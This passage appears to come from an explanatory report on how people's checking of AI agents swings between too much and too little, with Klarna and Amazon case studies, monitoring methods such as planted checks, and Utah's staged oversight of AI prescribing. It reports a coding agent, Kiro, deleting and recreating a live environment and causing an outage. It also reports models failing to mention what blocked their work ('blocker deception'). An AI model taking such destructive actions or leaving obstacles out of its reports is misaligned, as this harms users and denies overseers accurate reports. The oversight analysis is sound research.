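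Skill loss could also bring people back to an agent they have just abandoned. In Gao and Lee's model, operators can give up good automation because they overrate their own skill. A developer who has written little code for two years could easily make this mistake. After a serious failure by the agent, they might take the work back, discover how slow they have become, and return to the agent within weeks. This would be a single swing unless they forgot how slow they had been or became skilled enough to try again.

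Mitchell and colleagues suggest, without showing that it has happened, that training could create another feedback loop. Companies often use people's approval to judge and improve their AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour agents that write that way, which would make careful review even less likely.

The evidence for skill loss among people who supervise agents is still mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, studies of AI-assisted writing and developers' own accounts. None of these sources measures how many errors the same developers catch before and after a year of supervising agents. The testers' falling detection rate isn't evidence of skill loss either, because people do not lose years of expertise in one session. Mitchell and colleagues are not persuaded that people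 will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or practise on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend regular work without AI, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still alert. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they already sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Half also said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

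## Companies that gave AI more work and then took some back

Companies change how they use AI more slowly than individual developers, who can adjust how closely they check an agent from one prompt to the next. A company changes course by hiring or dismissing people and writing rules for thousands of staff, and its managers may not learn the results for months. These delays ought to make companies more likely than individuals to overshoot. Neither the payments company Klarna nor the retailer Amazon went through a full cycle, and it is doubtful that either reduced its use of AI at all, although both seemed to give AI too much work and then retreat.

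### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024, Klarna announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the chatbot did as much work as 700 full-time agents (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). It also said customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million gain from the chatbot and had changed how it hired.

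Klarna's figure of 700 agents is an estimate of capacity, not a count of dismissed staff. It works out at about 3,300 conversations a month for each agent, or more than 150 every working day. That is believable only if many conversations were very short or each agent would have handled several at once. One month was also too short to show whether dissatisfied customers would gradually leave.

Klarna appeared to reverse course in May 2025, over 14 months later. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that this had lowered quality. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), Klarna had stopped hiring for over a year while it built up its AI. Siemiatkowski now wanted to invest in human support and promised that customers would always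 be able to reach a person.

PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which the new workers logged in remotely and chose their own hours, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna employed through outside firms, so the pilot was not meant to take chats back from the AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still "AI-first" and, apart from hiring these freelancers, was still not replacing employees who left.

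The 2024 claim looks smaller given Klarna's "few thousand" outsourced agents. The chatbot may have handled most chats, but people were probably still doing most of the work, including the cases that took longest. Siemiatkowski did not publish a measure of the drop in quality. *The Star* notes that Klarna had outsourced more of its operations during the same lean period, so cheap human service may have caused some of the drop.

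Siemiatkowski clarified the remarks within two weeks of the interview, as Floyd March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. Klarna has since given AI other kinds of work. In November 2026, it announced a personal assistant that finds and buys products, arranges returns and books restaurants (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). The launch doesn't show how Klarna now divides customer service between AI and people, but the company does not appear to be retreating from AI.

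### Amazon's coding tools

Amazon pushed its engineers to use AI, especially Kiro, a coding agent it had released in July 2025. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a November memo in which Amazon told staff it did not plan to support additional coding tools from other companies. Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*.

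Press reports then linked AI to two sets of failures. The first was in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Decoder summarises the *Financial Times* account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed user error. It said that someone had misconfigured a role, the setting that determines what a user or tool may change, and that the same thing could have happened without AI.

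These accounts can be reconciled, because an agent with too much access can do damage that its users did not expect, and giving it that access is a human mistake. Amazon's account is consistent with overreliance on Kiro, but also with a careless setting that had nothing to do with how much anyone trusted the agent.

The second set of failures hit Amazon's retail website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in one week, including six hours when shoppers could not check out. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to Fortune (2026), someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

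Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one team's error spread too far. The weak safeguards explain why the mistake did so much damage, but not why the engineer made it. An engineer who acts on bad advice without checking it is relying on the tool too much, whoever wrote the code.

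The table sets out the timeline, including the changes that Amazon made or reportedly made.

| Date | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kiro causes a 13-hour AWS interruption | User error affects one service in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
| After the December event | | Amazon requires peer review for access to live systems |
| March 2026 | AI-assisted changes contribute to a series of retail outages | One incident involves AI advice; Amazon updates its internal guidance |
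| March 2026 | Senior engineers must approve some AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduces no new approval requirements for engineers using AI |
| May 2026 | Amazon drops an internal ranking of AI use and lets programmers use rival coding tools | |
| October 2026 | | Amazon revises its guidance to put results ahead of the choice of tool |

The reported rule on senior engineers would look most like a swing back to checking, but it is also the least certain step. Fortune (2026) attributes it to an email from Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of Amazon's retail technology. CNBC reported that Treadwell also wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. Amazon denies any new approval requirement, so the only added check that both sides' accounts support is the peer review introduced after December, which covers access to live systems whether or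 not an engineer uses AI.

The changes in May had more to do with cost and choice than with caution. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that employees had been running agents on meaningless tasks to climb the ranking, which raised concerns about computing bills. Slashdot's *Amazon Relents, Lets its Programmers Use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude* is about a wider choice of AI tools, which could easily have increased AI use.

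The October guidance is the clearest sign of a more selective approach. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a senior Amazon engineer asked colleagues to report when AI did not help with their work. Terkowitz called measures such as token counts, which show how much text a model has processed, deeply flawed. But Amazon kept measuring adoption, and Terkowitz encouraged managers to find out why the lightest users did not use AI more.

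### Why months of delay could cause overshoot

A broken website is obvious within hours, but a way of working that causes problems takes far longer to notice because someone has to connect incidents that different teams have treated as unrelated.

| Problem | When it began | When it surfaced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS interruption | December 2025 | The same day or the next | At most 13 hours |
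| Suspected pattern of retail incidents | July–September 2025 | March 2026 | About 5–8 months |
| Lower service quality at Klarna | Unknown | May 2025, in public | Perhaps up to 14 months |

Klarna's managers probably knew of the problem before Siemiatkowski discussed it, so the 14 months since the chatbot's first results are a rough upper limit on the delay. Long delays also occur without AI. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a bug that Microsoft introduced in July 2026 and that was in its live systems for over three months before it caused an outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents had played no part in the outage.

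Discovering the problem takes time, and managers then have to agree on its cause, find money, and recruit and train people. As with the payments clerk, a late response can continue after it is no longer needed.

Suppose a company needs 100 human agents alongside its chatbot but has cut the team to 60. Each month it recruits a quarter of its shortfall, and recruits take four months to become useful. The shortfall therefore stays at 40 for the first few months, and the company keeps hiring ten people a month. By month 7 it has the 100 agents it needs, but earlier recruits are still in training, and by month 10 the team has grown to 115. The company is now paying people to do work that the chatbot could do well enough, which is underreliance.

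The team would approach 100 without passing it if recruits were useful after one month, or if managers subtracted the people already in training from the shortage. Recruiting only a tenth of the shortage each month would also prevent the overshoot, but the team would still be ten people short after a year. A hiring freeze or a mass dismissal is a much stronger reaction than this gradual recruiting, or than one reviewer reading a few more payments.

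Companies also see many more cases than a single reviewer, so a chance run of errors should mislead them less, but only if staff report what they see. In *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, a comment on Amazon's October guidance, Neely (2026) warns that when adoption figures affect careers, people discuss AI's failures in private and leaders rely on filtered evidence. A company that rewards heavy use of AI may therefore further delay its own feedback about those failures.

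### Other explanations for the apparent reversals

Both companies had financial reasons for their decisions. Klarna entered 2023 facing steep losses, and a hiring freeze saves money whether or not a chatbot can do the work. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, and Roytburg describes how its explanations varied. Chief executive Andy Jassy had predicted that AI would shrink the workforce, but he later attributed the October cuts to culture, while a company memo about them cited "transformative technology". Headcount is therefore a poor measure of how much a company relies on AI.

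Publicity may have made the swing at Klarna look larger than it was. When Klarna announced that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents, it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have welcomed evidence of lower costs. By 2025, Siemiatkowski was saying that access to a human was important to Klarna's brand. The company's public statements had moved from one extreme towards the other, but no one has reported a fall in the chatbot's share of chats, the only quantity measured. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial interest in having its own engineers use the tool and in denying that the tool had caused an outage.

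The AI also changed. A chatbot that could handle only simple questions in early 2024 might reasonably take on harder ones in 2026, so a fall and rise in a company's AI use may reflect only the quality of its models. At Amazon, the wider choice of coding tools in 2026 makes it hard to compare incidents before and after the change.

News coverage is also selective, since journalists have little reason to write about a firm that gave AI a third of its customer service and kept that arrangement. They may also be too quick to blame AI for failures. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that a large AWS outage in October 2025 came from a defect in ordinary automation that managed internet addresses, not from AI-written code.

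Even a cluster of real failures may be due to chance. If a website averaged one severe incident a week and the incidents were independent, a week with four or more would happen by chance about once a year. Amazon has not published how often its retail site usually has severe incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual the week in March was. The site might also break more often because engineers were releasing more changes, even if each change was as safe as before.

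### What data on many firms would show

Surveying the same firms every few months could separate these explanations. The survey would need to record how much work AI did, how much of that work people checked, when errors occurred, when the firm found them, and any changes of model or budget. If the feedback loop causes swings, firms that discover errors late should swing more slowly than firms that discover them early, even when their budgets and models stay the same.

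Surveying different firms each time would not be enough to detect these changes. If 10 firms in 100 gave AI more work and another 10 took back the same amount, average use would not change. Surveying the same firms repeatedly would show all 20 changes, and could later show how many of those 20 firms changed direction again.

The coverage of Klarna and Amazon cites no such survey from 2025 or 2026, but Roytburg mentions an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which makes software for monitoring work. After workers adopted AI, the time they spent on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%. The analysis does not show whether their employers later changed how much work they gave to AI.

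Researchers may have to wait some time for a clear answer. In the simple model of the feedback loop, if a company adjusts its reliance on AI once a month and learns of errors five months late, a self-sustaining swing would take about 22 months. Two swings would take nearly four years, and Klarna announced its chatbot's first results less than three years ago.

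## How a swing could be detected and damped in deployed AI agents

A company that runs AI agents can look for swings between too much and too little checking by its staff without waiting years for a survey. The software behind the agents can record every approval, so a few months of logs may be enough. Damping a swing involves more guesswork, because most of the reasoning about what would work comes from control theory and very little from experiments on people.

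### What to record

The basic measure is the share of an agent's actions that someone checks before accepting them. People can open a request without reading it, so a log should also record how long each approval takes. If the typical time falls from 20 seconds to two while the actions stay as complicated as before, people have probably stopped reading. The log should count overrides too, where a person rejects or redoes the agent's work.

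For each error found later, the company should record when someone accepted the bad output and when someone discovered it. The gap between these dates is the delay in the feedback loop. A chart of errors by discovery date would mislead the payments clerk, because errors from a lax week would appear in the strict week that followed. A chart by acceptance date avoids this but makes recent work look too good, because many of its errors may not have surfaced yet. The company should therefore compare only weeks that are old enough for most errors to have emerged.

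People who check less find fewer errors, so these records cannot establish how reliable the agent is. To measure reliability, the company needs a second person to check a random sample of the agent's work in full, including work that the first reviewer accepted. If the error rate in this audit stays level while the share of actions that reviewers check rises and falls, the agent's performance is not causing the swing.

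### Planted checks

Airports measure whether bag screeners are paying attention by using software to add a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat, then tells them that it was fake or that they missed one. Because the airport knows where every fake threat is, it can calculate how many each screener catches.

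An approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer catches bad actions. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 actions by an agent, ten of them bad, and each rejects nine. Both have an approval rate of 99.1%, even if the first rejected nine bad actions and the second rejected nine good ones. If the company planted 20 known bad actions in each reviewer's work, the first would catch about 18 and the second might catch none.

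A small number of planted checks can measure one person's detection rate only roughly. If someone catches 16 out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A company would need to pool results from many reviewers, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers, or from many weeks, before treating a fall from 80% to 70% as real.

Planted checks also take up reviewers' time, and have to be harmless if someone approves them. They make bad actions more common, so reviewers may be more alert than they would be if they saw only rare real errors. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. A company looking for swings should keep the number and difficulty of planted checks constant, so that it doesn't mistake changes in the test for changes in the reviewers.

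### Telling a cycle from noise

In a regular cycle, a day of heavy checking tends to come half a cycle away from a day of light checking, and a full cycle away from another day of heavy checking. Autocorrelation measures this by comparing a record with a later part of itself:

r(L) = Σ [x(t) − m]·[x(t+L) − m] / Σ [x(t) − m]²

Here x(t) is the share of actions checked on day t, m is its average and L is the lag in days. If x(t) cycles with period P, r is negative at a lag of P/2 and positive at a lag of P.

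If a clerk learns of errors five working days late, a swing that neither grows nor fades in the delayed-loop model at the start has a period of 22 days. Suppose the share of payments the clerk checks averages 20% and moves in a smooth wave between 10% and 30%, with unrelated daily variation that has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The wave has a variance of 10²/2 = 50 and the daily variation adds 6² = 36, so the wave accounts for 50/86, or 58%, of the total variance. The autocorrelation is therefore about −0.58 at 11 days and +0.58 at 22 days.

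| What drives the checking rate | r at half a period | r at a full period |
|---|---|---|
| A sustained 22-day cycle with daily variation | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| A damped loop (k = 0.15, d = 5) that chance keeps disturbing; period about 28 days | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Slow drift, with 90% of each day's departure carrying over to the next (lags of 11 and 22 days) | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| Unrelated daily variation only | 0 | 0 |

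With 110 working days of data, or five cycles, unrelated daily variation would produce values between −0.19 and +0.19 about 95% of the time. The sustained cycle would stand out from this variation. The damped loop would probably produce a noticeable dip at half a period, but its peak of 0.09 at a full period would be too small to distinguish from unrelated variation. A dip without a later peak is therefore weak evidence of a cycle.

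The company should choose the lag in advance from the measured delay, because someone who tries 40 lags will find about two outside that range by chance. The test also works best on each person separately. If the swings of 50 people peak at different times, they can cancel out in the average.

Twenty-two working days is also about the length of a calendar month, so a clerk who skims during the rush at each month's end could produce the same result without any loop. Weekly habits have a similar effect at lags of 5, 10, 15 and 20 working days. One way to distinguish a loop from these calendar effects is to compare teams with different delays. If errors surface after three days instead of five, the model predicts a period of 14 days, while swings caused by a month-end rush would still be monthly.

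Changes in the mix of work can produce false signals too. Suppose the clerk checks 10% of domestic payments and 60% of foreign ones. If foreign payments rise from 10% to 40% of the work, the overall share checked doubles from 15% to 30%, even though the clerk's habits haven't changed. Reporting each type of task separately avoids this. To account for model updates, the company should log which model version took each action and audit each version's error rate.

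Estimating the gain directly is quicker but rougher. The company can measure how much a person's rate of unread acceptance changes each day, then compare that with how far the rate was from its usual level when the errors now surfacing were accepted. If someone with a five-day delay has an estimated gain well above 0.285, the model predicts that the swings will grow, and the company doesn't have to wait several full cycles to make that prediction. But people rarely have one fixed delay, and daily noise makes the estimated gain too low.

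### Spotting a sudden change

Autocorrelation needs months of data, which is too slow if a reviewer has just stopped checking. Factories have long used a cumulative-sum test for this kind of problem. It adds up small shortfalls, so that a lasting change triggers an alarm even if no single day looks unusual. For a clerk who normally checks 20% of payments, the running total could be:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + [20 − x(t)] − 3)

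The 3 allows for ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when S reaches 30. If checking drops to 11% and stays there, S grows by 6 a day and reaches 30 on the fifth day. One day at 5% adds only 12, and S falls back by that amount over four normal days. With the daily variation in the earlier example, a false alarm would occur roughly once in 900 working days if each day's variation were independent of the last. False alarms would be more frequent if habits carried over from day to day.

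A second total can track increases in checking, and a third can track errors in the random audit. If the audit alarm goes off before checking rises, the reviewer is probably responding to a less reliable agent. If checking falls sharply while audit errors stay level, trust or tiredness is a more likely cause. Comparing planted checks from the morning with those from late in the day could help distinguish trust from tiredness.

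### Comparing the dampers

A clerk with a delay of d = 5 days has a gain of k = 0.35, which is above the limit of 0.285 for that delay, so the swings grow. Shortening the delay to three days raises the limit to about 0.445, and halving the gain to 0.175 brings it below the existing limit. Another option is to keep the same gain and delay but change the checking rule only once every six days. The table shows how many percentage points each case is from the steady level, with the same start as in the opening example.

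| Day | No damper | Delay of 3 days | Gain of 0.175 | One change every 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 8 | −14.3 | −5.8 | −3.1 | 4.2 |
| 12 | −6.3 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 12.8 | 3.4 | −2.2 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 17.9 | −2.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 24 | −1.7 | −1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 28 | −23.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Waiting works well because each decision is then based on errors observed under the current checking rule. But a reviewer who has just loosened the checks might have to wait almost a week to tighten them again, so the waiting rule would need an exception for serious failures.

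Shortening the delay is the only one of these changes that doesn't slow the reaction to a real fall in reliability, but it requires spending money on faster tests and audits. The slowdown from a lower gain is fairly small in this model. If the agent suddenly became so much worse that unread acceptance ought to fall by 30 points, a clerk with a gain of 0.35 would complete that reduction three days after the first errors surfaced, and one with a gain of 0.175 would take six days.

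A company might try to lower the gain by having staff respond to a five-day average instead of the latest reports. But that average is, in effect, two days older than today's figure. Using it raises the delay from five days to about seven and lowers the limit from 0.285 to 0.209, which cancels some of the benefit.

Requiring a minimum share of checks doesn't stop the cycle. If the clerk must always check at least 10% of payments, the checking rate in the model settles into a swing between 10% and about 34%, repeating roughly every 20 working days. The minimum does limit the harm during the lax half of the cycle, and someone who trusts the agent completely still sees some of its errors. But rare errors are still found slowly. If 1% of an agent's 200 daily actions are bad, a careful reviewer who checks 5% of them will find one error about every ten days. People who have stopped using an agent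 need the opposite safeguard, such as letting it work on some cases in the background so they can see if it improves.

Limiting how much the checking rate can change each day also makes swings smaller without ending them. With a limit of one percentage point a day, the model settles into a swing of about 4 points either side of the steady level. But going from checking 20% of actions to 60% would take 40 working days, far too slow if the agent has become dangerous. A better rule lets people tighten checks as quickly as they like but loosen them by only one point a day. The first overreaction is then as large as before, but later swings stay between about 4 points too lax and 5 points too strict.

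Setting separate thresholds for widening and narrowing an agent's autonomy reduces the changes caused by chance. Suppose an agent's true error rate is constant at 2%, and the company audits 100 actions a week. If it widens autonomy after a week with two errors or fewer and narrows it after three or more, the agent's autonomy will change about 23 times a year. If it widens autonomy only after a week with no errors and narrows it only after five or more, autonomy will change about four times a year. However, if the error rate rises to 5%, the second rule takes nearly two weeks on average to narrow autonomy, while the first takes a little over one.

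| Damper | Main cost | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter delay | Faster tests and audits | Feedback helps people correct their reliance, but the experiments compared feedback with none, not short delays with long ones |
| Lower gain | Slower response to a real fall in reliability | Explanations that follow trust weaken its link with reliance, but researchers did not test whether they shrink swings |
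| Waiting between changes | Up to one delay before the next correction | None; control theory only |
| Minimum share of checks | Reviewers' time, even when the agent is reliable | Companies use it, but without a test of its effect on swings |
| Daily limit on changes | Very slow tightening, unless the limit covers only loosening | None; control theory only |
| Separate thresholds | Slower response to moderate changes | None; control theory only |

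Combining several dampers could create new problems. In their conceptual review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn that a remedy for one risk can make another worse, as when warnings lead to alarm fatigue. Planted checks and compulsory reviews could exhaust people in the same way.

### Utah's staged oversight

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 combines several of these ideas. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne, and doctors' oversight loosens in three stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) give the same outline but differ on some details.

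| Stage | ABC News, citing the company | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription in advance | One physician approves each prescription in advance |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or escalation | A physician reviews a sample each week |

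According to ABC News, the first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These minimum periods resemble the rule of waiting between changes, since most errors that surface within a few weeks will be found before oversight loosens again. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds the company to its safety protocol and requires all parties to sign any change to it, so a physician who has grown comfortable with the system cannot officially stop checking.

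The first stage can detect a poor system but not a rare danger. Suppose each of the 100 patients gets one prescription. If physicians would agree with 92% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, it would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95 agreements. The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations, and at exactly 96% the chance would be about 79%. Even if none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

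The delay in finding errors grows as oversight loosens. In the first stage, physicians find errors before patients receive anything. With a monthly sample, an error might surface four weeks later or never. If ten of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong and caused no reported side effects, a 10% sample would contain at least one of them only about 65% of the time. With a delay of 20 working days, the simple model's limit falls to 0.077, so a strong reaction to a bad sample could easily overshoot. The two published accounts list the conditions for loosening oversight but give no matching threshold for tightening it again.

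Utah's earlier pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, ties oversight more closely to the type of task. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and that, after that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. A good record in one class therefore doesn't reduce the checks on another.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law that officials posted on 24 November. Under the draft, review of a patient's care would be adequate only if a clinician judged the specific output before it reached the patient and had the power to change or reject it. Sampling, later checks, and review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time would not count, so the later stages of either pilot would not qualify. AI systems that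 treat patients without adequate review could operate only under temporary agreements with the state. The distinction is useful for any agent, because checking a sample can measure the system's reliability but does not protect people whose cases were left out of the sample.

### Agents that adjust how often they ask

Utah's officials decide when oversight changes, but software can also make that decision for each action. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a prototype coding agent that learns when to ask permission from a developer's past approvals and denials. The agent scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security and how the developer responded to similar actions. In the demonstration, it carried out actions scoring above 0.90 without comment. It also carried out those scoring between 0.20 and 0.90, but listed them in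 a summary for later inspection. It waited for approval before carrying out any that scored below 0.20.

The middle band makes the change from full autonomy to manual approval less abrupt. Hedwig also learns separately about different parts of a project, so a denial in one area does not have to bring back prompts everywhere. Developers can revoke its autonomy in one area and keep it in the others. Some checks, such as those on a file the agent has not read before, remain no matter how often a developer approves.

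Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with invented approval histories, so there is no evidence yet of how real developers would respond. With a cautious history, Hedwig asked for approval on six of 11 changes, including all four that an AI judge marked as ones the developer would want to see. Claude Code, following written instructions from the same imaginary developer, asked about two of those four. With a permissive history, Hedwig asked four times, although the judge marked no questions as necessary. Each result comes from a single run.

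A more serious problem is that Hedwig cannot distinguish a considered approval from an inattentive one. It prompts a developer less often once they have approved at least 90% of its actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so many inattentive people would pass this threshold. Carelessness would then reduce prompts, as good work by the agent does. Planted checks could help if the agent counted a developer's approvals only while the developer was still catching the checks.

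An automated reviewer can also introduce instability. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a model that reviews the riskier actions of agents in the coding tool Cursor. Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly to look for "flapping", such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times. They treated flapping as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear, and rewrote them until its decisions became more consistent. Without such tests, users could mistake inconsistent blocking for a change in the agent. In use, the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include an interruption.

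### Obstacles that agents do not report

An agent can lengthen the delay by leaving information it already has out of its report. Suppose the payments agent needs a supplier's latest bank details but the file is missing. If it reports this, the clerk can fix the problem the same day. If it uses last year's details and reports only that the payments are ready, the clerk may not find out until the supplier complains.

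OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this problem "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so part of the remedy may take little effort.

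If unreported obstacles stretched the typical delay from five working days to 20, the swings of a clerk with a gain of 0.15 would grow instead of shrinking. A company could measure how often an agent leaves obstacles unreported by planting some in its tasks, much as it plants errors for reviewers. For example, it could remove a necessary file from a copy of a real task and check whether the agent's final report mentions the missing file.

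### When another AI does the checking

Some companies now have AI models check the work of other models, and the checkers' behaviour can also depend on what they have seen before. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which four agents must combine their answers to escape a room. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's answer. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong combination, but if nobody submits a combination, it eliminates an agent at random. Three agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong.

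Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with copies that did not. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Reduction | Partner wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% | 2.8 |
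| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% | 5.2 |

The four more capable models greatly reduced their checking of a reliable partner. After an early failure, the partner usually regained this trust more slowly than a partner with a clean record gained it, and checking was usually still higher at the end of 11 games. Sonnet was an exception, with the same average whether or not there was an early failure.

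Two failures in a row did more lasting damage to trust than two failures four games apart. After consecutive failures, Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 24% when the failures were spread out. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so clustering mainly changed which teammate the models checked. If people react similarly, an audit that reports a month of errors at once could harm trust more than one that reports each error as it is found.

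More checking did not make the teams safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and survived the least often, and 99% of its deaths came from games where nobody submitted an answer in time. This result depends on the game's heavy penalty for delay, which many workplaces do not have. The samples were also small, at five to ten runs for each condition involving memory. As in most of the experiments on people, the errors followed a fixed schedule, so no self-sustaining cycle could appear.

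Developers can remove an AI checker's memory of earlier work, which they cannot do with a person. Its level of checking then cannot swing with its past experience of a partner. The drawback in Chen's game would be a lot more checking, because the four more capable models checked between 2.4 and 6.7 times as often without memory as they did with a partner they had learned to trust.
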